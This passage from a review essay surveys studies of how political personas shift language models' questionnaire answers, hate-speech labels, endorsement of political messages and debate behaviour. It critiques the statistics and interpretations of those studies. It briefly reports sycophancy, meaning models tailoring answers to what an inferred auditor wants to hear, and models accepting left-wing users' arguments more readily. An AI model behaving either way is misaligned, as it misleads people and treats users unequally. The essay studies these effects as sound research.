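and the share due to the choice of model has the same form. Personas explained 88 per cent of the variation on the economic axis and 93 per cent on the axis from progressive to traditional values. The choice of model explained 2.5 and 0.7 per cent. On a separate axis for the power of government, the personas' share was even higher, at 96 per cent.

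These figures depend heavily on which personas the researchers wrote, so they are not a measure of the models' pliability alone. Suppose that seven models differ from one another with a standard deviation of 5 points on a 100-point scale, and that a set of extreme personas produces averages with a standard deviation of 20. Ignoring everything else, the personas explain 20² / (20² + 5²), or 94 per cent, of the variation. If the same models were given mild personas whose averages had a standard deviation of 5, the personas' share would fall to 50 per cent.

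Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the personas' share is high partly because of the design. They argue that the design does not explain the models' low share, since a model whose answers did not shift with the persona would have raised it. This is only partly right, because both shares have the same denominator, so extreme personas also shrink the models' share. In the example, replacing the mild personas with the extreme ones lowers the models' share from 50 to 6 per cent, even though the differences between the models do not change.

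If personas moved one model's answers less than others', the difference would mostly appear in the interaction, the variation that arises because models respond differently to the same persona. The interaction accounted for 8 per cent of the variation on the economic axis and 5 per cent on the social values axis, several times the share for the choice of model. These shares depend heavily on the study's design. The audit by Sakhawat and colleagues varied the wording of the question instead of the persona, and the choice of model explained more than 90 per cent of the variation.

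Averaged over the 12 personas, the models' answers moved between 24 and 33 points on the 100-point scales. DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 moved least, and Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview moved most. Even the smallest average shift was large, but these averages are too uncertain for the exact order of the models to be reliable.

In DeepSeek, the only model on which the researchers ran extra checks, neither the persona's length nor randomness explains the movement. The neutral persona ruled out length, and lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.1 only reduced the hardline authoritarian persona's effect from 46 points to 41.

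### Do models resist one direction?

In Bernardelle and colleagues' table, models seem to move more easily towards the authoritarian right than towards the libertarian left. But they start in the libertarian left, so they have less room to move in that direction. The difference alone therefore doesn't show that models resist being pushed left, or that their training made them especially responsive to authoritarian instructions.

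Bućan and colleagues therefore use two measures. Displacement is how far the persona moved the model from its default position. Proximity is how far the model ended up from the position the persona was aiming for, so a lower number means a closer match. If b is the default, p the position with the persona and t the target, then on a single axis

displacement = |p − b| and proximity = |t − p|.

A model might score −4 by default on the compass's economic axis, which runs from −10 to +10, then +5 with a right-wing persona and −9 with a left-wing persona. The right-wing persona moves it further (9 points versus 5), but the left-wing persona brings it closer to the corresponding pole (1 point away versus 5). A researcher who reported only the distance moved would conclude that the model is easier to move to the right, while one who reported only the distance from the pole would conclude that it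 follows the left-wing persona more closely.

The hardline right-wing persona moved the seven models by 52 points on average and the radical left-wing persona by 38, counting movement on both main axes. Yet the models ended up farther from the economic target with the right-wing persona (11 points) than with the left-wing one (8 points).

Debevc and colleagues found the same pattern in answers to individual statements. They tested eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, using 300 combinations of language, wording and answer format for each persona, and counted how many answers pointed in the requested direction. With no persona, 71 per cent of Gemma 3 27B's economic answers pointed left and 29 per cent right. A libertarian-left persona raised the left-wing share to 84 per cent, and an authoritarian-right persona raised the right-wing share to 77 per cent. The authoritarian-right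 persona shifted the answers far more (48 percentage points, against 13), but the model still answered less consistently in that role.

So there is no good evidence here that models are harder to move right. It is less clear whether they are unusually easy to move toward authoritarian positions. On the social axis, Bućan and colleagues' authoritarian persona moved the models further than the libertarian one (49 points against 26), but it also left them closer to the target (17 points against 27), which the starting point alone can't explain.

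Part of the reason is probably that the social personas don't match this axis. They are mainly about liberty and state power, while the axis runs from progressive to traditional values. The questionnaire's government axis, which runs from 0 (full authority) to 100 (full liberty), is a fairer test. The models' average default on it was about 56. From that default, the authoritarian persona moved them down to about 6, which is 89 per cent of the distance to 0, and the libertarian persona moved them up by 29 points, which is 67 per cent of the distance to 100.

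Bućan and colleagues call the difference in how far models move in each direction geometric, meaning that it comes from where the models start. On the libertarian-authoritarian axis, some of the difference remains after allowing for the starting point. This doesn't show that the models shift especially easily toward authoritarianism, because the libertarian persona may describe someone with more moderate views on government. Nobody has established that the two persona descriptions are equally extreme.

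The same problem affects the labels. A "left leaning libertarian" doesn't have to be in the far corner of the compass. A persona at −4 on economics already leans left, so a model that leaves it there has followed the instruction, but measuring success by distance from the pole would count this as a failure.

Even the points on the scale may not be comparable. Raising the chance of an answer from 90 to 95 per cent halves the remaining doubt, while going from 50 to 55 per cent does much less, yet both count as 5 points. In work on moral choices, *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) uses the change in log-odds instead:

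s = ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) − ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the chance of an answer before the instruction and p′ the chance after it. The move from 90 to 95 per cent then counts as 0.75 and the move from 50 to 55 per cent as 0.20. Applied to political statements, this would stop movements near the edge from looking small merely because they are near the edge.

Another possible reason left-wing instructions have little effect is that models already assume that whoever asks political questions expects left-wing answers. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* asked six models to describe the person most likely to be asking each of 30 partisan questions. The models tended to describe someone like a researcher, but the average asker scored 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the midpoint. The explanation therefore depends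 more on what models assume researchers want to hear than on any assumption that the asker is left-wing.

### Where stronger wording stops helping

Making a left-wing economic persona more extreme often failed to move models' answers further, a pattern Bućan and colleagues call saturation. Five of their seven models were less left-wing on the economic axis with the most extreme persona than with the intermediate one. Across both main axes combined, three of the seven moved less with the most extreme persona.

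The models did not seem to hedge when given radical personas. They chose "neutral" in only 2 per cent of their answers with the radical left persona and in under 1 per cent with the extreme libertarian and authoritarian personas, compared with 38 per cent with no persona.

Bućan and colleagues suggest that safety training may begin to counteract the instruction at the extremes, or that the models may have reached the limit of what they learned to express. They also take the saturation as evidence that sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is not the only cause of the movement. I find this argument weak because the models were already within 8 points of the left-wing pole on average, so they had little room to move further and a few changed answers could reverse the order. The persona's content might matter too. A revolutionary who thinks all private wealth is theft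 could reject a modest welfare reform that a social democrat would strongly support, which would count as a step to the right on a questionnaire. Looking at which answers changed would help separate these explanations.

Refusals barely affect these results. To check that the format wasn't hiding them, the team gave DeepSeek explicit permission to refuse any question. It refused 5 of 420 times (1.2 per cent) across the authoritarian, libertarian and radical left personas. The team did not repeat this check on the other six models. In the follow-up experiments with personas that combined two positions, the models answered all 19,600 questions they were asked in a role. The few refusals in those experiments all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it had no persona. Giving a model a role, even an extreme one, seems to make it more willing to answer.

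### Similar shifts, different reach

The seven models also changed their answers to largely the same questions. For each pair of models, Bućan and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the two models' changes in answers across the 70 questions, where 1 means that the changes put the questions in the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation averaged 0.79 for the hardline authoritarian persona, 0.81 for the hardline right, 0.73 for the radical left and 0.66 for the radical libertarian. With the authoritarian persona, all seven models moved in the same direction on about three-quarters of the questions.

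Agreement was much lower with the mildest personas, between 0.34 and 0.46, and rose with each step in intensity. This makes sense if a moderate description leaves a lot to interpretation, while a hardline one makes most answers obvious.

High correlations could arise because most of the models start from similar positions, even if they don't share an internal picture of ideology. If all seven strongly disagree with a statement by default and the persona clearly calls for strong agreement, they will all show the largest possible change, but none can change much if they already agree. The team's significance test shuffled the questions at random, which removes the effect of similar starting positions along with any effect of a shared picture of ideology, so the test can't show which one explains the correlations.

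Models differ more in their ability to combine positions. In the two follow-ups, each model played four personas, one for each corner of a map. The researchers joined the four resulting positions into a four-sided shape and measured what percentage of the map it covered. One map combined economics with the power of government, and the other combined economics with social values. This table sets those areas beside the average movement in the main experiment:

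| Model | Average movement, 12 personas | Area, economics and government | Area, economics and social values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 33.3 | 30.9% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 33.3 | 38.7% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 31.4 | 33.6% | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.2 | 15.3% | 11.3% |
| Grok-4.3 | 28.8 | 33.9% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 26.5 | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 | 24.0 | 14.5% | 10.6% |

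Area exaggerates the differences a little, because a model that moves halfway from the centre to every corner covers only a quarter of the map. Even so, Grok covered more than twice as much of both maps as Claude, although the two moved by almost the same amount in the main experiment. Claude evidently follows a persona with one strong position much more fully than a persona with two. An audit that used only single-issue personas would not have shown this.

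Four personas also can't show the full range of a model's answers, and another wording might move them further. *POW* (2025) describes an audit of 27 models that uses eight extreme roles on the compass, including some that take a position on only one axis. Its design assumes that models know the Political Compass Test and can therefore answer in line with such a role. That is reasonable for finding out what a model is able to say, but memorised answers to the test then count towards the model's measured range.

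### Short labels, detailed descriptions and the centre

A September 2026 study by Debevc and colleagues compares short and detailed versions of the same political roles. The short versions name an ideology, and the detailed ones describe the person's economic and social principles in several sentences. The study used five wordings of each, so the comparison depends less on a single phrase than the label experiments did.

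The detailed descriptions moved the larger models further, mainly on the economic axis, but made no difference in models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. The authors suggest that small models can't connect a longer description with each statement. The larger models' shift may not mean that they play the role better, because a description of someone's economic principles already contains the answers to some of the statements, while a bare label leaves the model to work them out.

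Across all wordings, the range of scores could be very large. Gemma 3 12B's economic score was −2.7 by default, +6.9 as a supporter of laissez-faire economics, and −7.4 as a Marxist. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, stayed near the centre whatever the persona, and its answers matched the requested direction exactly as often as expected by chance.

This table shows how often the largest model in each family gave an answer on the requested side. For the default and the centrist persona, which have no side, it shows the percentage of answers on the libertarian-left side:

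| Persona | Gemma 3 27B: economic | Gemma 3 27B: social | Qwen 3 32B: economic | Qwen 3 32B: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 70% | 67% | 69% |
| Centrist | 64% | 71% | 64% | 67% |
| Libertarian left | 84% | 94% | 79% | 89% |
| Libertarian right | 85% | 70% | 76% | 68% |
| Authoritarian left | 89% | 53% | 83% | 46% |
| Authoritarian right | 77% | 81% | 67% | 75% |

The centrist persona made the answers milder but hardly changed which side they were on. Gemma 3 27B chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" for 61 per cent of the economic statements by default, but for only 21 per cent as a centrist. Milder answers bring the compass position closer to the centre, so a reader who saw only the coordinates could conclude that the model had adopted more balanced views. A human centrist might side with the right on some issues and the left on others, but the model did very little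 of that. Checking the individual answers would show whether telling a model to be a centrist has neutralised its lean or only softened its answers.

With the authoritarian-left persona, both large models gave clearly left-wing economic answers, but their social answers were close to chance. Averaged over the seven models that responded at all, 74 per cent of economic answers and 48 per cent of social answers were on the requested side. Refusal doesn't explain the weak social results. When the researchers let the models write out their reasoning first, a search found refusal phrases in only 0.04 per cent of the explanations for social statements.

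The written answers suggest that some of these failures are reasonable. In the authoritarian-left role, Gemma 3 27B rejected the claim that one race is superior by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity. It rejected "an eye for an eye" on the grounds that crime has social causes. The compass test scores both as libertarian answers, but a committed communist could give either of them and still want a powerful state. On Bućan and colleagues' questionnaire, which scores state power separately, four of seven commercial models landed in the authoritarian left when they played a matching persona. That study also used different models and a different persona, so its result doesn't prove that the compass test caused the failures. Giving both questionnaires to the same model in the same role would be a fairly easy way to check.

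The age of the models limits all of these results. Debevc and colleagues used open models from 2025, and the newest commercial models in any of these experiments are those Bućan and colleagues tested in May 2026. No persona tests of models released since then appear to have been published yet.

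## What political personas change in tasks other than questionnaires

A persona that changes a model's answers to a political compass questionnaire may not change how the model does other tasks. People mostly use models for these other tasks, such as deciding whether a post breaks a website's rules. Among models without personas, Sakhawat and colleagues found no link between compass position and errors in labelling the news.

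### Labelling hate speech

Civelli and colleagues tested this with the extreme personas they had picked from the edges of the compass. Three text models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-32B) and three models that also read images played these personas again to label hate speech. The text models labelled 10,000 texts and the image models labelled 458 memes from a Facebook collection, in each case as 100 personas per quadrant. The text models also labelled 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, as 200 personas from the economic left and 200 from the economic right. Human annotators had already labelled all this material.

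Personas barely changed accuracy in most models. Without a persona, the text models matched the human labels on 77 to 81 per cent of the texts, and personas raised this by an average of 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points. Two of the image models lost about a point or less. The third, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fell from 64 to 57 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the team's description of all the changes as negligible. With a persona, this model flagged only 3 to 6 per cent of the memes and missed more than 90 per cent of the hateful ones, whatever the persona's politics.

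The personas did change how much the models flagged. These are the shares of items that each group of personas labelled as hateful:

| Model | Authoritarian right | Authoritarian left | Libertarian right | Libertarian left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 30.2% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 31.5% | 34.7% | 35.2% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29.1% | 28.2% | 28.3% | 32.5% |
| Idefics3-8B (memes) | 10.1% | 11.2% | 11.8% | 12.9% |
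| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (memes) | 3.2% | 3.0% | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (memes) | 48.6% | 48.1% | 45.1% | 53.2% |

The libertarian left flagged the most in five of the six models. The authoritarian right flagged the least only in the two Llama models and in Idefics3, which is based on Llama. In all three Qwen models, the authoritarian right flagged slightly more than the authoritarian left.

With Llama-3.1-70B, the libertarian-left personas flagged about 520 more of the 10,000 texts as hateful than the authoritarian-right ones did, yet the two groups' accuracy differed by only one percentage point. The study's other figures imply that human annotators had labeled about 200 of these extra texts hateful and about 310 acceptable, so the correct and incorrect flags mostly cancel out in the accuracy score. A website that hid every flagged text would hide about a sixth more texts if it used the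 libertarian-left personas.

### Agreement within and across quadrants

If politics affects the labels, two personas from the same quadrant should agree more often than two from different quadrants. Civelli and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of items that two personas label alike and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Two personas that each flag 30 per cent of the texts would agree on 58 per cent by chance. If they actually agree on 93 per cent, κ is 0.35 / 0.42, or 0.83.

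The team also reported Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. These are the results for the 10,000 texts:

| Model | κ within quadrants | κ across quadrants | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.856 | 0.828 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.878 | 0.840 | 0.63 |

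The gap grows with model size, including in the two Qwen image models (0.07 for the small one and 0.37 for the large one), but it is still small in practice. In Llama-3.1-70B, two personas from the same quadrant gave the same label to about 94.2 per cent of the texts, compared with about 92.4 per cent for two from different quadrants.

The authoritarian-left personas don't fit the pattern. In each of the three text models, they agreed more with the libertarian-right personas than with one another. In Llama-3.1-70B, κ was 0.862 between the two groups and 0.851 within the authoritarian left. This supports the suspicion that the selection put unrelated personas into the authoritarian-left quadrant, with no obvious reason to judge hate speech alike.

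### Attacks on one's own side

The political differences were clearest in the Reddit posts, where Civelli and colleagues compared left-wing and right-wing personas with an odds ratio. The odds of a flag are the chance that a persona flags a post divided by the chance that it doesn't. The ratio divides the left-wing odds by the right-wing odds, so a value above 1 means that the left-wing personas flagged more. Llama-3.1-70B flagged 69.6 per cent of the attacks on liberals with left-wing personas (odds of about 2.3 to 1) and 51.0 per cent with right-wing personas (about 1 to 1), which gives an odds ratio of about 2.2.

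| Group attacked | Odds ratio, Llama-3.1-8B | Odds ratio, Qwen2.5-32B | Odds ratio, Llama-3.1-70B | Flagged by left and right personas, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 2.14 | 1.98 | 2.19 | 69.6% and 51.0% |
| Communists | 2.47 | 1.63 | 1.78 | 68.8% and 55.0% |
| Democrats | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.93 | 64.9% and 49.0% |
| Left-wingers | 2.12 | 1.74 | 2.23 | 61.2% and 41.4% |
| Right-wingers | 1.76 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 63.1% and 75.9% |
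| Republicans | 1.54 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 55.5% and 68.0% |
| Conservatives | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 53.9% and 61.6% |

In the small Llama model, left-wing personas flagged more attacks on every group than right-wing personas did. In the two larger models, personas on each side flagged more of the attacks on their own side than the opposing personas did. A general readiness to flag attacks can't explain why the side that flagged more changed with the target, so the larger models must have connected the persona with the group under attack.

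Civelli and colleagues conclude that personas defend their own side and play down attacks on opponents. The second claim is uncertain because they report no labels for these posts without a persona. The right-wing personas may have become more lenient about attacks on liberals, or the left-wing ones may have become stricter. Human annotators had judged all 688 posts hateful, so the test can't show whether a left-wing persona would also flag harmless criticism of liberals.

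### What the prompt asked for

The prompt required the model's whole analysis to reflect the persona's "likely values, biases, worldview and sensitivity level to hateful content", which amounts to a request for partisan labels. It also described the model as an expert working to "specific guidelines" but didn't include any. Llama-3.1-70B was therefore following the prompt when it flagged more attacks on its persona's own side, and probably following it better than the 8B version could.

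This weakens the paper's warning about bias hidden behind apparent neutrality. A moderation company would be more likely to give the model a written definition of hate speech and tell it to apply that definition to everyone. Partisan labels from the same personas under those instructions would be much stronger evidence of unwanted bias. The experiment does show that a model can infer a partisan reaction from a description to which the researchers added no political label.

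The significance tests are also too lenient. They treat the 79,800 pairs formed by the 400 corner personas as independent, but each persona appears in 399 pairs, so one unusual persona can affect hundreds of them. Every comparison was significant at the strictest level, even for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where κ was 0.414 within quadrants and 0.398 across them. A better test would shuffle the quadrant labels among the personas many times and count how often the shuffled labels produced a gap at least as large. The large differences on the political posts would probably remain significant, but the smallest ones might not.

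The agreement gap comes from a minority of the texts. All 400 of Llama-3.1-70B's personas gave the same label to about 58 per cent of the texts. On the other 42 per cent, two personas from the same quadrant agreed about 87 per cent of the time, and two from different quadrants about 82 per cent. A text counted as disputed if even one of the 400 personas dissented, so not all of these texts are controversial. Among the political posts, 96 per cent were disputed. The effect of a persona therefore depends heavily on the material, and a test of mostly obvious cases will understate it.

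### An earlier study with the opposite conclusion

In their smaller 2025 study, which used one model, IDEFICS-3, and 60 personas, Civelli and colleagues had concluded that political personas have minimal influence on hate-speech detection. On 1,000 memes, agreement (κ) was 0.863 between personas in the same quadrant and 0.851 between personas in different quadrants. When they added explicit political labels to 40 personas from the economic extremes, agreement between left and right was still high, at 0.875. The labelled personas divided somewhat more clearly only on a second collection, of tweets with images, where κ was 0.859 within the right, 0.849 within the left and 0.807 between the two.

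The data from the two studies are largely consistent. In the later study, the same model had a κ of 0.863 within quadrants and 0.843 across them, again on memes. The conclusion changed mainly because of the larger models and the political posts.

The first set of memes may also have been too easy for IDEFICS-3, which labelled 91 per cent of them correctly but only about 61 per cent of the unseen memes in the later study. Its training data probably included many of the first set with their labels, which would leave little for a persona to change. But when the team repeated the agreement test on memes whose labels weren't public, the gap was even smaller (0.831 and 0.828), so memorisation can't be the whole reason for the weak effect in this model.

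Newer models differ considerably in how much their political personas disagree with one another. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) had three models label 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hateful. Each persona was a single attribute, such as an age, a religion or "right-wing". They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows more than two raters. In Mistral Medium, personas with different political views had an alpha of only 0.57, while every other kind of attribute reached at least 0.83. Political views also had the lowest agreement in GPT-OSS-120B, but the alpha was still 0.81, and no persona moved that model far from its usual labels. In Qwen3-32B, agreement was low for nearly every kind of attribute, and political views and education tied for the lowest at 0.52.

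The right-wing persona came closer to the human labels than the left-wing one in Mistral and GPT-OSS, but that doesn't mean it understood the posts better. All three models overrated how offensive posts were, with or without a persona, and the right-wing persona's higher threshold partly corrected this error. The models also had to pick out the words that justified each label. Mistral's political personas agreed on these words nearly as well as its other personas did, which suggests that they often relied on the same words but rated their seriousness differently.

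### Reading political messages

A persona may change whether a model supports a message, as well as whether it judges the message acceptable in moderation tasks. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) asked six small open models to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to endorse real tweets and news passages. The models answered as a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user. Half of the messages used a persuasion technique such as slogans, name-calling or appeals to fear.

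On tweets about the war in Ukraine that used these persuasion techniques, the right-leaning user's ratings averaged 3.4, the left-leaning user's 2.4 and the typical user's 2.1. On tweets without them, the left-leaning and right-leaning users both averaged about 3.4. The gap was smaller for news passages with these techniques, at 3.6 for the right-leaning user and 3.0 for the left-leaning one. The researchers didn't sort the messages by the side they favoured, so these results don't show that the models regard right-wing people as fond of propaganda. In the news passages, the right-leaning user's ratings rose most on topics such as border security and immigration arrests, where the content may have mattered more than the technique.

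Yeste and colleagues separated these influences by showing a model the same posts under different authors' names. Before Spain's general election of 29 November 2026, they collected 1,075 posts by three party leaders: Pedro Sánchez of the centre-left PSOE, Alberto Núñez Feijóo of the centre-right PP and Santiago Abascal of the radical-right VOX. They removed the leaders' and parties' names from the text. The model, gpt-oss-20b, then judged each post as each of 300 personas under four conditions, with either no stated author or one of the three leaders named as the author, so each comparison is between one persona's reactions to the same text. It gave −1 for rejecting a post, 0 for a neutral reaction and +1 for supporting it.

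The personas had no political label, so the researchers grouped them by the left–right placements that the model had given them, and kept those placements out of the judging prompt. This table shows how much each name changed the average reaction:

| Personas | Sánchez | Feijóo | Abascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.29 |
| Centre | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| Right | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.07 |

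Any name lowered support, but left-wing personas penalised Sánchez least and right-wing personas penalised Feijóo least. This is better evidence than the moderation experiment provides that a persona's position on a questionnaire carries over to another task, because the judging prompt didn't mention the persona's ideology. But the prompt did tell the model to play the persona, and the moral scores in many descriptions were a clue to the persona's politics.

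On posts about corruption, every group penalised every leader, and left-wing personas penalised Sánchez about as heavily as Feijóo (−0.34 and −0.33). But on posts about the economy, Sánchez's name slightly raised support among left-wing personas.

Some combinations made little sense, such as a post defending the government under the name of an opposition leader. A keyword check flagged 46 per cent of the posts as implausible under at least one name, and these mismatches received larger penalties. They may have inflated the overall effect, but they can't easily explain why the left and right reacted differently, since both groups read the same posts under the same names.

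The personas also mostly ranked the leaders in the same order as Spanish survey respondents with similar politics. Yeste and colleagues compared them with 48 monthly surveys by the state polling institute, from April 2022 to October 2026. Among left-wing respondents, the order matched in every survey. Among right-wing respondents, it matched in every survey until the end of 2024 but in only 4 of the 20 since then, as Abascal caught up with Feijóo. The model's training data ends in June 2024, so its right-wing personas may reflect older opinion. Matching the order is a fairly easy test, since three leaders can be ranked in only six ways.

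### Motivated reasoning

The Spanish personas' reactions look like motivated reasoning, the habit of weighing information so as to reach a conclusion one already prefers. But models without a persona don't seem to reproduce the human pattern. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political experiments that had involved 8,558 people. In one, participants learned where the parties stood on an energy law, and those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position.

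The researchers gave ten models the same information and questions, then compared the models' average answers with people's across the experimental conditions. No model showed a strong positive correlation in any of the four experiments, and the highest was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini in the energy experiment. Several models skipped so many questions that the researchers had to exclude them from some comparisons, and Claude 4.5 Haiku had to be excluded from all four experiments.

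A model with no assigned party has no party to defend. But Yeste and colleagues cite research by Dash and colleagues in which models with political personas judged evidence by how well it fitted their assigned identity. Adding a persona may therefore produce behaviour that the model doesn't otherwise show. It is much harder to establish whether the model reasons in a biased way or only writes what a biased person would conclude.

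### Personas in debates

In debates, a model has to maintain a persona in its own words. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, gave four small models eight personas, from far left to far right, and had them reply to 180 Reddit discussions. Olejnik also had a language model score each reply from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the persona's style, tone and political stance, to show that the whole process could run locally on open models. The median score was between 4.1 and 4.3. When the scoring model was also given the discussion, the score of a sarcastic right-wing persona fell by about half a point and that of an encouraging moderate rose.

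No people checked these scores, and the scoring model was a version of one of the four models it scored, although it gave that model the lowest scores. Each persona wrote only one reply to each discussion, so the results can't show whether a model drifts back towards its default position in a longer conversation.

In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) gave the tested model no persona and instead varied the politics of the user arguing with it. They rebuilt 5,376 debates from Debate.org, a website where people argued opposite sides of a question, and replaced one debater with a model. By the last turn, the model accepted the arguments of left-wing users in 39.0 per cent of cases, of right-wing users in 15.5 per cent and of radical right users in 3.3 per cent.

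Real debaters choose their own positions, so this could simply mean that the models agreed with left-wing conclusions. The team therefore ran about 150,000 further conversations on the compass test's 62 statements, with other models playing the users. In one version, users of every political orientation argued for both sides of each statement. A left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because the state is too powerful. Human annotators recognised the intended orientation in 92 of 100 sampled arguments.

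The models still responded more favourably to the left. When users defended the conservative side of a statement, the models accepted the arguments of left-wing users in 37.0 per cent of cases and those of radical right users in 10.8 per cent. For the progressive side, the figures were 80.1 and 45.9 per cent. After adjustment for other differences, left-wing users had an advantage of 13.6 percentage points over ordinary right-wing users. However, the arguments differed, and some may have been better than others, so the models may have responded to particular arguments rather than to the kind of person making them.

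These results are compatible with the finding that models' answers move to the right when a conservative Republican asks the questions. A model's answers can move towards a right-wing user's views while the model still agrees with that user less often than with a left-wing one.

The preference also depends on training. Elbouanani and colleagues further trained copies of Qwen3-8B on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. The copy trained on Wikipedia favoured left-wing over right-wing users by 13.1 points, while the one trained on Grokipedia favoured right-wing users by 1.2. In the larger Qwen3-32B, the advantage for left-wing users fell from 8.6 points to 0.1.

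## Whether a role-played stance reveals the model's own dispositions

Gemma 3 12B gave strongly right-wing economic answers when playing a supporter of laissez-faire economics and strongly left-wing ones when playing a Marxist. A reader who saw both sets of answers would not conclude that the model holds both views. The mistake is easier to make when the reader sees only one role. If a chatbot defends one-party rule while playing an authoritarian, for example, a reader may think it is revealing its own view.

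### The inference and its weak premise

Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The model expressed view X while playing persona P.
2. A model can express X in a role only if it is already inclined towards X.
3. So X is the model's own view.

The first premise can fail under forced choice, which records an answer even when the model would otherwise have argued both sides. The second premise is weaker. To answer as a Marxist, a model needs to have learned what Marxists tend to say, and its training text contains plenty of writing by Marxists and by their opponents. Producing X shows an inclination towards X only in the sense that every model is inclined towards everything it can write, whereas the conclusion requires a tendency that appears when nobody has asked for it.

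A weaker version of the argument relies on patterns across many roles rather than single answers. The simplest pattern is range, the set of positions that instructions can get a model to express. Bućan and colleagues argue that range matters more in deployment than the default position, because a company can steer the model through the system prompt. Range is a fact about the model, but it doesn't show what the model would say unprompted.

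How easily a persona moves a model is hard to interpret. If one word moves a model to the libertarian left but it takes a full paragraph to move it to the authoritarian right, the model may lean toward the libertarian left, or the one-word label may have been clearer. The model may also have started near the libertarian left, which a researcher could check more directly by testing it without a persona.

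The direction of a model's errors is more informative. Suppose a left-wing persona has a target score of −8 and a right-wing one has a target of +8, and the model scores −8 and +4. The midpoint is −2, so if the two descriptions are equally extreme, something other than the roles has probably shifted the answers left. The midpoint for Gemma's two roles is about −0.25, although its default score was −2.7. A role that specifies a person's economic views seems to leave little room for the model's usual lean, so roles that leave those views open are better for detecting it.

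### Four readings of one answer

Suppose a model playing "a right leaning authoritarian young mother" agrees that good parents sometimes have to spank their children. The model may tend to agree with that statement even without the persona. It may associate such mothers with approval of spanking. It may be responding only to the word "authoritarian", and not to the person described. Or it may be giving the answer it predicts the questioner wants.

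One answer can't separate these readings, but changing the prompt can, because they predict different results:

| Change to the prompt | Model's own tendency | Picture of the group | Obedience to the label | Guess about the questioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole persona | Agreement stays | Agreement goes | Agreement goes | Agreement stays |
| Keep the label, but make the mother a socialist historian | Stays | Weakens | Stays | Stays |
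| Replace the label with details such as strict churchgoing and a police career | Stays | Stays | Goes | Stays |
| Say that a different kind of person is asking | Stays | Stays | Stays | May change |

These predictions describe pure cases, and real answers probably mix several influences. Some earlier results already rule out the simplest account of labels, because personas with the same label gave different answers, and the Spanish personas reacted to party leaders along political lines without any label in the prompt.

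The first row of the table is also hard to interpret, because an answer that stays the same when the persona is removed could come from the model's own tendency or from its guess about who is asking. Even a prompt with no persona contains instructions and a format from which the model can infer the likely questioner.

### The case that there is no view beneath the roles

Some researchers doubt that the model has a tendency of its own for the roles to hide. The best-known statement of this position is by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They start from what a language model computes:

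P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ),

the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. A persona is part of w₁ … wₙ, and so is a system prompt describing a helpful assistant. If a researcher deletes the persona, the assistant's role remains, and the answers that follow are that character's answers. In the authors' phrase, "it is role-play all the way down".

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to explain how a model plays a role. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks to it, while a model gives answers that fit its earlier ones without having picked anything. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. They think a prompt similarly leaves many characters possible, and each reply narrows the set.

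A researcher could apply the same check to political personas by asking a model playing a conservative farmer about a new tax and regenerating the reply 20 times. If the replies range from support to opposition, the prompt described many possible farmers and the model had not settled on one. Studies that set the temperature to zero can't detect this variation.

Shanahan and colleagues also suggest asking the same question in different contexts, which can expose a character who tells each listener something different. Default political positions do well on the first check because they vary little between runs, but experiments have found that they vary much more when the questioner changes.

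The weakest point of this account is its scope. The paper is about base models, and it describes the effect of further training on its metaphor as unclear. Nearly all political persona experiments use instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to sound like one character. Shanahan also acknowledges on his web page *Large Language Models* that future systems could gradually make it legitimate to speak of their beliefs more literally.

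### The case for a stable default character

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, set out the main alternative in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). They agree that a base model learns to simulate many characters. In their account, further training then selects and refines one of these, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished chatbot behaves. They cite Shanahan and colleagues as predecessors, so the two sides share most of their account of how models work, but they differ on how much importance to give the default character.

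Some of the evidence comes from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. Researchers can compare the average activations in replies that show a trait with those in replies that don't:

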